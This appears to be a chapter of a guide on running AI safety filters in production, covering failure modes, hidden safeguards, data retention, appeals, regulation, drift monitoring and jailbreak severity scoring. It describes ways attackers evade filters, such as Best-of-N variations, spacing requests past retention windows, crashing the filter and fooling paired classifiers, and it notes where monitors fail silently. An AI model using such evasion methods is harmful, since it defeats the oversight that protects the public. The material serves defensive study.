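A filter fails open if the service lets traffic through when the filter isn't working, and fails closed if the service stops the traffic. Under Cloudflare's new rules, a failing component first tries the last settings that worked, which Cloudflare calls failing "stale". If that isn't possible, the component fails open or closed depending on whether reduced protection would be better than no service. Cloudflare's bot-detection system now fails open, because downtime for every website would be worse than a few hours without bot scoring.

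On the invented service, a one-hour filter failure affects about 417,000 exchanges. Failing open lets through about four harmful exchanges that the filter would have stopped. Failing closed stops those four but also refuses all the others, which is about 105,000 exchanges refused for each harmful one stopped. In ordinary use, the filter wrongly blocks only about 53 exchanges for each harmful one it stops. A filter can therefore be well worth running even if its failure doesn't justify shutting down the service.

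This calculation assumes that attackers behave as usual during the failure. If they learn that the filter is down, they may send far more harmful requests, so a service that fails open shouldn't announce the failure. Failing closed can also move the risk elsewhere, because people who lose access to a filtered chatbot may switch to one with weaker protection. Krebs on Security (2025) raised a similar possibility after Cloudflare's November outage, suggesting that companies ask, among other things, whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services.

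#### When the filter fails on one request

When the filter can't process a particular request, the service should usually refuse it (fail closed). If the service lets the request through (fails open), any prompt that makes the filter crash or time out could work as a jailbreak. Suppose 0.01% of checks on the invented service end this way. Refusing those exchanges would block about 1,000 a day, a fifth of the number the filter already blocks by mistake.

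The service also has to keep each filter crash from affecting other users. Otherwise, an attacker could repeatedly send a prompt that crashes the filter, shutting down a service that fails closed or removing everyone's protection on one that fails open. A team can look for such prompts before release by sending the filter very long, malformed or otherwise unusual inputs.

#### When the whole filter is down

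If the whole filter is down, the best response depends on the harm it guards against. In every case, the team should first try the last version that worked or an older filter. If neither is available, these are reasonable choices:

| What the filter guards against | What the service does |
|---|---|
| Insults and off-topic requests | Fails open |
| Scams and ordinary malware | Fails open for a short, fixed time, with tighter limits on new accounts |
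| Minors using features meant for adults | Closes those features and leaves the rest running |
| Serious help with weapons of mass destruction | Sends requests to a weaker model, or fails closed if it can't |

Anthropic already sends flagged Fable 5 requests to an older, weaker model, and a company could do the same with all requests while a filter is down. It would need enough computing power to run that model for everyone, and the model's own filters couldn't depend on the failed component.

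AI agents complicate the choice, because stopping one halfway through a task can itself do damage, for example by leaving a database half updated. But an agent can usually wait longer than a person in a chat, so the service can pause it at a safe point and let it continue once the filter is working again.

If the service fails open, it should keep a record of the unchecked exchanges, where the law and its privacy policy allow. Once the filter is repaired, the team can run it on those exchanges to count the harmful ones and find accounts that used the outage to get dangerous help.

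## What users are told, what data is kept and what the law requires

People whose conversations are used to test a new filter rarely know it. During a silent run, they get the same answers as before, and the main drawback for them is that somebody may read what they wrote. Once the filter acts, it can also block or change their answers, which gives them more reason to want an explanation. In June 2026, Anthropic released safeguards that changed the answers people received without telling them, and reversed the decision a day later.

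### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Fable 5 notified users whenever its filters for hacking, biology or distillation switched them to another model. It did not notify them when a further set of safeguards, meant to limit help with building the most advanced AI models, was active. These safeguards worked by changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity while it answered, or fine-tuning a small part of it, according to Anthropic's original system card as quoted by Willison (2026) in *10th June 2026*. Fable would still answer a question about training infrastructure or chip design, but less well.

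Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. A figure of 0.05% also circulated, but *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, in the newsletter thezvi, reproduces the same passage with 0.03%. The revised card gives no figure. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations sent average amounts of traffic, Fable would have weakened about 30% of their answers. The true share was probably lower, since companies that build AI models presumably send more requests than most.

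*11th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained its reasoning. People can probe a visible filter by rephrasing a request until it gets through, so the filter has to catch the rephrased versions too, which takes time to get right. A hidden filter doesn't show people whether a request got through, so Anthropic could make it narrower, release it quickly and expect very few false positives.

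This has some merit. The automated attack that the UK's AI Security Institute developed requires only knowing whether a system refuses. But Anthropic had announced the safeguards in a public document, and a well-funded rival could have looked for them by testing Fable on problems with known answers. An ordinary researcher who got a weakened answer would be more likely to blame the research idea.

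Anthropic's reasoning also covers the number of false positives but not the harm each one does. A weakened answer could mislead someone for weeks, whereas a visible block may waste a few minutes. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared the safeguards would prevent academics from benchmarking the model. Users also can't report a mistake they can't see, so Anthropic would have lost one of the main ways of finding false positives.

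The researcher Nathan Lambert made a narrower complaint in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, but asked why it hadn't built one for AI research as well. Others objected to any restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Making the safeguards visible doesn't answer his objection.

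Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives. It hasn't published how many more, so outsiders can't check how precise the hidden version was.

Anthropic has since begun to discourage probing in another way, by charging for some requests that it refuses before the model produces any output. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, an Anthropic help page for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, explains that the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. It makes thousands of attempts expensive without hiding the filter. Wrongly blocked users pay too, though Anthropic limits the charge to biology, distillation and AI development, where it reports its lowest false positive rates.

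### Why testing needs stored conversations

Reviewers can't check whether a flag was right if the company has already deleted the exchange. Detecting some attacks also requires stored data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, each of which may look unremarkable by itself, hoping that one will work.

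Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day storage of requests and answers on Mythos-class models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that the rule affected organizations with "zero data retention", under which the provider analyses each exchange and then discards it.

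By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored exchanges. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic also promised not to use the data for training or for any purpose other than safety. A safety filter is a trained model, so a company that makes this promise should say whether it may train filters on the data.

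With 30-day storage, the invented service would hold 300 million exchanges, about 3,000 of them harmful. A thief or a court order could expose any of the stored exchanges. A patient attacker could also exploit the 30-day limit by sending two related requests 40 days apart, so that they are never in storage together.

Many regulated companies could not accept the rule. Some work under laws that restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and adding a company that stores their data can mean notifying all their customers and changing contracts. On 1 September, Anthropic responded with a system that it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that data for serious misuse and stolen login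 details and send any flags to the customer, so nobody at Anthropic has to read anything.

Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in the autumn and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready. The Stack notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

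The arrangement moves the work of checking flags to the customer. If a bank's security staff find that 98 of 100 flags were wrong, Anthropic learns this only if they report it, and they may define harm differently from Anthropic's reviewers. The arrangement suits cases where the customer is the victim, such as when a password is stolen or an AI agent misbehaves, but it works badly if the customer's managers are responsible for the misuse, because they may receive the warning themselves.

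### What a team can measure when it keeps nothing

A filter can still run silently on traffic that the company doesn't store. It scores the exchange, updates a few running counts and discards the text.

| Question | Nothing kept | Flags and a small sample kept | Everything kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the filter flag, by language or product? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What would a different threshold flag? | Yes, from totals for each range of scores | Yes | Yes |
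| How many flags are wrong? | Only by an AI labeller's unchecked judgement | Yes | Yes |
| How many known harmful test exchanges does it catch? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much real harm does it miss? | No | Roughly | Roughly |
| Would next month's version do better on the same traffic? | No | Partly | Yes |
| Is somebody spreading an attack over many requests? | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |

An AI labeller could judge each flagged exchange before the company discards it. But people couldn't remove the labeller's false alarms afterwards, as they did in the earlier example. To compare an old filter with a new one, the team would also have to run both at the same time.

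Storing coded versions of prompts is only partly useful for detecting attacks. Anthropic temporarily keeps hashed prompts, which are scrambled codes that can't be read as text, for zero-retention customers who use a feature that speeds up repeated prompts. An ordinary hash gives identical prompts the same code, but changing one letter produces a completely different code. Such codes could reveal someone sending the same prompt 500 times, but not the slight variations of a Best-of-N attack.

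The data in the middle column is often enough for a test. On the invented service, a team that kept all 5,095 daily flags and the 22,500 unflagged exchanges it sampled earlier would store about 0.3% of traffic. With that data, it could estimate precision and look for misses near the threshold. A company that wants to keep everything therefore needs a reason beyond measuring the filter's errors, such as catching attacks that unfold over weeks.

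Another option is to test only on customers who allow storage and apply the results to the rest. This is risky because the customers who refuse are disproportionately banks, hospitals and law firms. A hospital's conversations mention drugs and disease far more than average, so a weapons filter might flag them much more often.

### What a user sees after a flag

When a filter on Opus 5 or 5.5 triggers a fallback to another model, the user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. Users who prefer to edit the request themselves can turn off automatic switching. Anthropic's API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, by default returns a refusal with a reason. Developers then decide what to tell the people using their products.

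The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. A notice that mentioned only "your message" would then mislead the user about the cause.

The weaker model also stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and switching back can trigger the filter again because the original text is still in the conversation. As a result, if a filter flags 0.05% of requests at random, conversations have 50 requests each and nobody switches back, the weaker model answers about 1.3% of all requests, roughly 25 times the flag rate.

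Companies have to decide how much a notice should reveal. Naming the category of harm helps an innocent user more than an attacker, who usually knows which rule the request breaks. Highlighting the exact phrase that raised the score would help an innocent user even more, but it would also show an attacker what to change. Naming the category and the source of the flagged material (the message, a file or a search result) seems a reasonable compromise.

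Users can report a wrong block through a feedback button. Anthropic uses these reports to narrow its filters, but a report doesn't unblock the request, so the user still has to rephrase it or accept the weaker model's answer. That may be tolerable for a single question, as when Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was sent to the weaker model. The same question worked normally the next day.

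### Getting a wrongful ban reversed

A closed account does much more damage than a refused answer. In late November 2026, Google locked the software developer Noah Dunnagan out of a Google account, including Gmail and Google Photos. Google's message suggested that a computer program might have created the account, according to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. Dunnagan had been trying to reactivate a dormant second account to redeem a free trial. Infobae's *Google resuelve el bloqueo erróneo de cuentas de Gmail* (2026) reports that access returned less than 17 hours after Dunnagan posted a public complaint, with help from Google DeepMind employees who saw it.

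The filter in this case looks for hijacked and fake accounts, not harmful conversations. Playtech's *Google i-a blocat contul din greșeală* reproduces a statement in which Google called the lockout a false positive and said that such errors are rare, but gave no rate. On a service with a billion accounts, even an error that affected one account in a million each year would lock out 1,000 people. Few of them could attract millions of views or would know someone at the company.

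Google's remedy was to let more people unlock their accounts with a code sent by text message. This is a good correction because it adds evidence the filter didn't have and needs no reviewer. A chat filter has no equally quick way to check whether someone asking about a virus is a scientist, and the verification programs described earlier are the nearest substitute. Google also says that when someone misuses one of its AI products, it normally gives a warning first and then disables only that product, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

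If the code doesn't work, the user can appeal. Google's *Your account is disabled* warns that the whole account stays unavailable if the appeal fails and that Google limits how many appeals it will review for some violations.

In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, examined a permanent account ban for the first time. It agreed that Meta was right to remove an Instagram account that had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. But Meta had acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and the Board was troubled that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Personal connections therefore mattered for a missed threat, as they did for Google's false alarm.

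More than 750 public comments on the case met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who didn't know why Meta had banned them, or who said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation. Some had paid for a subscription that promised human support and still got no useful help. Like the complaints about Roblox, the comments can't show how often Meta is wrong, but they clearly describe how its appeals fail.

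The Board set out principles for the whole industry, though it made no formal recommendations. It said companies should tell people which rule they broke and what part automation played, and that even banned users should be able to see those reasons and appeal. Users should be able to explain their side in writing, and companies should prioritize human review for borderline cases. The Board also criticized Instagram's penalties for jumping from a ban on live broadcasting to permanent removal. A temporary suspension in between would do less harm when the company is mistaken.

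Human review is practical if few people need it. If 2% of the 5,000 people wrongly blocked each day on the invented service appealed, and each appeal took five minutes to review, one reviewer could handle a day's appeals in just over eight hours.

### EU rules on testing in real conditions

The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing done before an AI system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, as a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. The exemption therefore doesn't cover a silent run on live users.

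Article 60 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*) applies special rules to real-world tests of the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, not to all live tests. The list includes certain uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education, migration and policing. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon doesn't appear to fit any of the listed uses.

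Some related systems might fall under Annex III of the EU AI Act. The annex covers using biometric data to sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics. EU law protects people against age discrimination, so a face scan that estimates users' ages might be covered. The annex's entry on monitoring workers could also apply to an employer that used a filter's flags to evaluate its staff.

A company that tests a high-risk system under Article 60 needs a plan approved by the national authority. It must register the test, normally finish within six months, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires informed consent from participants. The company must tell them the purpose, length and possible inconvenience of the test, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason.

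*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. A new Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in another group of regulated products, which includes vehicles and aircraft. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for those in Annex III and August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products. Neither change brings ordinary chat filters under Article 60.

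Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. The code's chapter on safety and security lists filtering of inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards. It also lists staged access to a model, such as starting with vetted users and admitting more people as monitoring results come in. The code doesn't tell companies to release a filter in stages, for example to 1% of users and then to 10%. A signatory that did so would still have to keep the model's overall risk acceptable while most users lacked the filter.

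### Data protection and accuracy

The AI Act leaves the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, almost entirely in force (Osborne Clarke, 2026, a copy of the Act that includes the July changes). For most filter tests, the GDPR matters more than the AI Act. A company needs a legal basis for reusing conversations, and for safety testing it would often rely on "legitimate interests". It then has to show that the test serves a real purpose, that it needs the data, and that users' interests don't outweigh its own. Users can object to this use of their conversations.

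The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Keeping 0.3% of traffic to measure errors is much easier to defend under this rule than keeping all of it. The GDPR gives stronger protection to conversations about health, religion, politics or sex life, and companies can't justify using them by legitimate interests alone. This is a problem for a filter that looks for biological weapons or self-harm, because many of its false positives will be conversations about someone's health. For business customers, the AI company usually handles data on the customer's instructions, so the contract largely determines what the company may test.

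People have a right to contest some decisions made by a machine alone, if the effects are legal or similarly serious. One refused answer probably doesn't qualify, but losing an account needed for work might. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend an account and to disclose any use of automation. Larger online platforms can't leave complaints entirely to machines. These duties clearly apply to social networks, but it is less settled whether they apply to private conversations with a chatbot.

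Britain regulates accuracy more directly. The Online Safety Act requires the regulator, Ofcom, to consider how accurate, effective and free of bias automated detection technology is before recommending it in a code of practice. Under Ofcom's code on illegal content, services that search for known child abuse images should strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, and have people review a suitable share of the detections. Where age checks must be "highly effective", Ofcom requires them to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair.

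Ofcom sets no minimum percentage for these qualities. A company has some freedom in choosing its threshold, but it must be able to explain its choice, which requires measuring both kinds of error. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services on which users share content, so it fits one-to-one chatbots imperfectly.

### Does testing a protection require consent?

The case for asking users' consent is that their conversations belong to them. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness hasn't agreed to let a stranger label the conversation, and a clause deep in the terms of service is poor evidence of agreement. The reaction to Fable 5's hidden safeguards shows that even a published policy can unpleasantly surprise people.

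The argument against asking users for consent is that a filter mainly protects other people from them, and an attacker shouldn't be able to veto it. Asking would also spoil the test. Suppose half of ordinary users on the invented service agree to take part, but only a tenth of those who send harmful requests do. The test would cover about 5 million exchanges a day but only 10 of the 100 harmful ones. The team would need ten times as long to see the same number of attacks, and the attackers who agreed would probably be careless ones.

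The count of false positives would be distorted too. Suppose half of the 5,000 daily false positives involve people discussing an illness, and only a fifth of those people agree to the test, compared with half of everyone else. The test would record 1,750 false positives in half the traffic, which suggests 3,500 in total. The team would underestimate the problem by 30%, mostly by missing people discussing an illness, whom the filter wrongly flags most often.

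Article 60 allows police to test systems without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome harms the people involved and that their data is deleted afterwards. A silent run can come close to meeting these conditions. US rules for federally funded research similarly allow researchers to skip consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable.

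By that standard, a company can reasonably run a filter silently on everyone if it has first given a general notice that it tests safety systems on live conversations. The notice need not give dates or describe what the filter looks for. Letting employees or contractors read the conversations is more intrusive. The company could remove names first and let people opt out of human review. It could also record how many people opt out in each product and language, so that it knows where its estimates are weakest.

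Asking for consent makes least sense once the filter starts blocking, because anyone could avoid the filter by declining. Users also cannot consent for outsiders who may be harmed because the comparison group doesn't have the new filter. At that stage, a notice and a working appeal are more useful protections than consent. The company can publish the results after the test, when attackers have less to gain from knowing that it took place.

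## Watching for drift and attack after full release

A filter can pass every stage of its release and still get worse in the following months, because the traffic it scores keeps changing. Engineers call this drift. In its report on the filters that guard against weapons misuse, Anthropic acknowledges that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically".

### Why a working filter decays

News events change what people talk about, as happened when Anthropic's nuclear filter flagged people discussing the Middle East. The model behind the filter also changes. A new version may write longer answers or run for hours as an agent, and a filter that reads the model's internal activations needs a new probe for that version.

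Attackers' methods also improve over time. By January 2026, Anthropic's filter had withstood 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS (2026). A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute had an automated attack that worked on systems of this kind. This reduced the skilled labor needed to break the filter, even though the filter itself was no weaker.

The filter also causes drift. Suppose the invented service trains each new version of the filter on its last three months of traffic. Once blocking starts, people who ask plainly for malware give up or learn to disguise the request, so plain requests become rare in the training data. Biologists who keep getting refused leave, and their harmless questions disappear from the data too. If the team also saves work by using the old filter's outputs as labels, the new version will learn the old one's mistakes, which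 include about 98% of its flags.

A team can limit this by keeping labeled examples from before enforcement in its training and test data. Sandoval and Topcu ran a similar check after retraining a filter on a new kind of attack. They rescored 1,290 exchanges not used in the update. In each of five runs, 4 to 8 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 3 to 8 changed from wrong to right, so the filter lost very little of its earlier accuracy.

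### Estimating when the filter is wrong

Sandoval and Topcu's method, regime-conditional verification, estimates how often a filter departs from its owner's written policy. It works like this:

1. An AI judge applies the written policy to a set of recorded exchanges and labels each one safe or unsafe.
2. The filter gives its own verdict on the same exchanges.
3. A small probe learns to predict, from the filter's internal activations, when a "safe" verdict is wrong. Another learns to predict when an "unsafe" verdict is wrong.
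4. On live traffic, the system reverses any verdict that the relevant probe considers more likely wrong than right.
5. A monitor counts the verdicts that look doubtful and raises an alarm if the count stays above its usual level.

The method uses two probes because a wrong "safe" verdict always means missed harm and a wrong "unsafe" verdict always means a wrongful block. Two probes did better than one in all 60 comparisons.

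Sandoval and Topcu tried the method on three filters and two public datasets. Agreement with the policy rose in all six combinations, but the side effects differed:

| Filter | Dataset | Missed harm that the method caught | Harmless exchanges blocked before | Harmless exchanges blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
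| WildGuard | PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| Beaver | WildGuardMix | 55% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuardMix | 35% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 29% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

On the invented service, Beaver's seven-point rise in the first row would mean 700,000 more wrongful blocks a day. A team guarding against rare harm would have to reverse "safe" verdicts much more cautiously, and so would catch less of the missed harm.

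The method also makes a filter agree with the judge, even where the judge is wrong. WildGuard's verdicts on WildGuardMix matched human labels 98.7% of the time before correction and 95.7% afterwards.

#### Detecting and repairing drift

To test the monitor, Sandoval and Topcu mixed a new category of harm into traffic guarded by Llama Guard 3, slowly raising the new material's share from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. It also raised an alarm on 14 of 90 streams that contained no new material.

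A simpler monitor that watched only the filter's scores also caught all 100. It was slightly slower, at 13.4%, but had no false alarms on the same 90 streams. The stronger reason to use the more elaborate method is that a team can repair its probes without retraining the filter.

After an alarm, the team labels 300 exchanges, updates the probes and tests them on another 300. It accepts the update if recall falls by no more than five points and the rate of wrongful blocks rises by no more than five points. In 79 of 100 runs, an update passed within four attempts. Recall improved in only 44 of those 79, and the median gain was 1.4 points. Many of these updates therefore changed little, and a test on 300 labels is too imprecise to measure such small changes.

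Repeated repairs can also hide an attack, because after each repair the monitor treats the latest attack as part of normal traffic. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series of attacks, and two of the series ended with an attack that raised no alarm. A team should keep comparing current traffic with traffic from the original release, as well as with last month's.

All of this drift was artificial, and the exchanges were short and in English. The method also requires access to the filter's internal activations, which customers who rent a filter usually don't have.

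### Watching the scores and asking a second classifier

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests two alarms. One monitors a single filter's scores, and the other compares that filter with a second classifier.

The first alarm saves 100 or 200 early scores as a reference and compares them with the same number of the latest scores. For each score, it calculates what share of each group lies at or below it. The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For example, if 90% of the reference scores but 60% of the latest ones are at or below 0.1, the statistic is at least 0.3. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest value in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

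Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. All 800 runs raised an alarm. In 694 of them, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream with no change raised no alarm. With the 100-score window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average.

Real drift is much harder to detect, because traffic doesn't switch overnight from harmless to mostly harmful. When Leong simulated a partial change, this alarm was reliable only once about 20% of the traffic had changed. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, needed 4%. On the invented service, 4% is 400,000 exchanges a day, while normal traffic includes 100 harmful ones a day. Neither Leong's alarm nor Sandoval and Topcu's would detect a tenfold rise in weapons requests. Both suit filters for common problems, such as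 insults, and can reveal large changes in harmless traffic.

The score alarm also reacts to text that differs from what it was calibrated on, whether or not that text is harmful. In one set of 300 supposedly harmful texts, the software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, which left 200 of them with nothing harmful, but the alarm still went off. When Leong fed it a realistic mixture of harmless prompts, including code and creative writing, false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on that mixture reduced them to 2.6%.

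After an alarm, Leong tried to correct the filter automatically without new labels by giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the calculation gave every old example the same minimum weight, so the correction did almost nothing and produced no error message. A fix helped two of them on one kind of change, but a team shouldn't rely on this correction instead of labeling.

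#### When the second classifier disagrees

An attack that makes a harmful request look harmless also makes the request's score look normal. When Leong used such attacks against one filter, the filter's score alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

A second classifier can help detect attacks because an attack designed for one classifier often fails on another. Leong collected 49 attack prompts that the first filter scored as safe and raised an alarm whenever a second classifier's score was unusually far from the filter's. Comparing against Llama Guard 3 caught 37 of the 49, comparing against a smaller classifier caught 46, and using both comparisons caught 48. Random text of the same length set off the Llama Guard alarm only 6 times in 49, so the alarm wasn't just reacting to gibberish.

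Leong set the alarm level at the 95th percentile of disagreement on ordinary prompts, so about 5% of ordinary traffic would set it off, or 500,000 alarms a day on the invented service. A general-purpose model, gpt-4o-mini, did better, flagging 41 of the 49 attacks and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts, but that rate would still produce 70,000 alarms a day.

The second classifier is therefore more useful for choosing what people should read than for blocking. If those 70,000 exchanges included 4 of the 5 that the first filter misses each day, reviewers would find one miss in every 17,500 exchanges. That rate is slightly worse than they would get by reading the exchanges just below the threshold, but the second classifier can find harm that the first filter scored very low.

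An attacker who can study both classifiers is harder to stop. With full access to two closely related classifiers, Leong's simulated attacker got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged as harmful. By contrast, none of 50 attacks that worked on the first filter alone got past Llama Guard 3. A company should therefore keep the second classifier's identity and verdicts private.

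The second classifier can also fail silently. Some models reason before they answer and, if the token limit is too low, run out of tokens before giving a score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models gave no valid scores in 100 attempts each. The software replaced each empty answer with a default score, so the monitor appeared to be working. OpenAI's o3 needed about 46 tokens to give a valid score half the time on harmless prompts, and 117 on attacks. A team that tests its limit only on harmless prompts may therefore set it too low for attacks.

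### Reading a moving flag rate

Suppose the invented service's flags rise from 5,095 to 7,000 a day. The cause may be more attacks, a harmless topic that has become popular, or a fault. Reviewers can start by labeling a random 500 of the day's flags. About 9 are harmful in a normal sample of 500. Reviewers should find about 143 if attacks caused the whole rise, or about 7 if a harmless topic or a fault caused it.

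The team can send a fixed set of old exchanges through the live service again to distinguish a fault from a harmless trend in what users discuss. A new topic doesn't change the results, but a wrong threshold file or a bug that feeds the filter the wrong text usually does.

| What has happened | Harmful share of flags | Verdicts on old exchanges | Known harmful test exchanges caught |
|---|---|---|---|
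| More attacks of a familiar kind | Rises | Same | Same |
| A harmless topic becomes popular | Falls | Same | Same |
| A fault makes the filter flag too much | Falls | More flags | Same or more |
| A fault makes the filter miss harm | Usually falls | Fewer flags | Fewer |
| Attackers give up | Falls | Same | Same |
| Attackers find a way past the filter | Falls | Same | Same |

The last two rows look identical. In both cases the overall flag rate hardly moves, so the team has to watch the number of confirmed harmful flags. If that number fell from 95 to 60 a day, a daily sample of 500 flags would contain about 6 harmful ones instead of 9, a difference that could easily be chance. Over a week, the samples would contain about 41 instead of 65, which is probably a real drop.

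To tell whether attackers have been deterred or are evading the filter, staff can look at accounts that it caught last month. If these have gone quiet, their owners may have given up or opened new accounts. If they are still active and the second classifier now flags their exchanges, their owners have probably found a way past the filter. Fresh red-teaming also helps, because testers can look for holes without waiting for an attacker to reveal one.

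### Responding to a reported jailbreak

Outsiders sometimes find a way past a filter before the developer does. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a site that manages reports of security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. A team that receives a report should try to reproduce the jailbreak, test whether small changes to it also work, search any stored traffic for earlier uses, and check whether other available models already give the same help.

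Companies can't treat every jailbreak report as an emergency, so they need some way to decide which ones to fix first. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research by one of its authors that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

Anthropic proposed a draft scale for this, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it with Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026). The rating adds up scores on four axes:

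| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Existing tools do as well | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works almost at once |
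| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

The total sets a minimum level, which staff can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a popular Java logging tool that became public in December 2021. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. That alone sets the score at CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is. The same behavior would have scored higher in December 2021, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time.

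By this logic, the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably score at or near zero, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. The US government still thought it serious enough to restrict the model. A shared scale would have given both sides the same questions to argue about, but it wouldn't have settled which tools to use as the baseline.

#### Criticism and uptake

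Anthropic modeled its scale on CVSS, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that CVSS became a poor guide to what to fix first, because it ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers, but Anthropic's four axes don't measure this difference.

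Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning the scale used to rate their own products. It prefers a neutral body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and is developing a broader scoring system called AIVSS. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS, as is Anthropic. The objection is still reasonable, because a company that rates jailbreaks of its own products has an incentive to decide that other tools could already do what the jailbreak allows.

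The score described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* depends 40% on how many companies and models a jailbreak affects, 30% on how many subjects it works for, and 30% on how dangerous the answers are. A technique therefore scores higher if it works on many companies' models, whereas Anthropic's scale measures whether attackers gain anything they didn't already have.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar framework. It also has four axes, each scored from zero to three, and gives the most weight to capability gain. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's proposal "strikingly similar" but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying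 on the framework before then.

Kumari writes in *Explained* that the new framework, too, rates attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. A company that receives a jailbreak for biological weapons needs its own criteria to rate it.

### When to tighten, loosen or roll back

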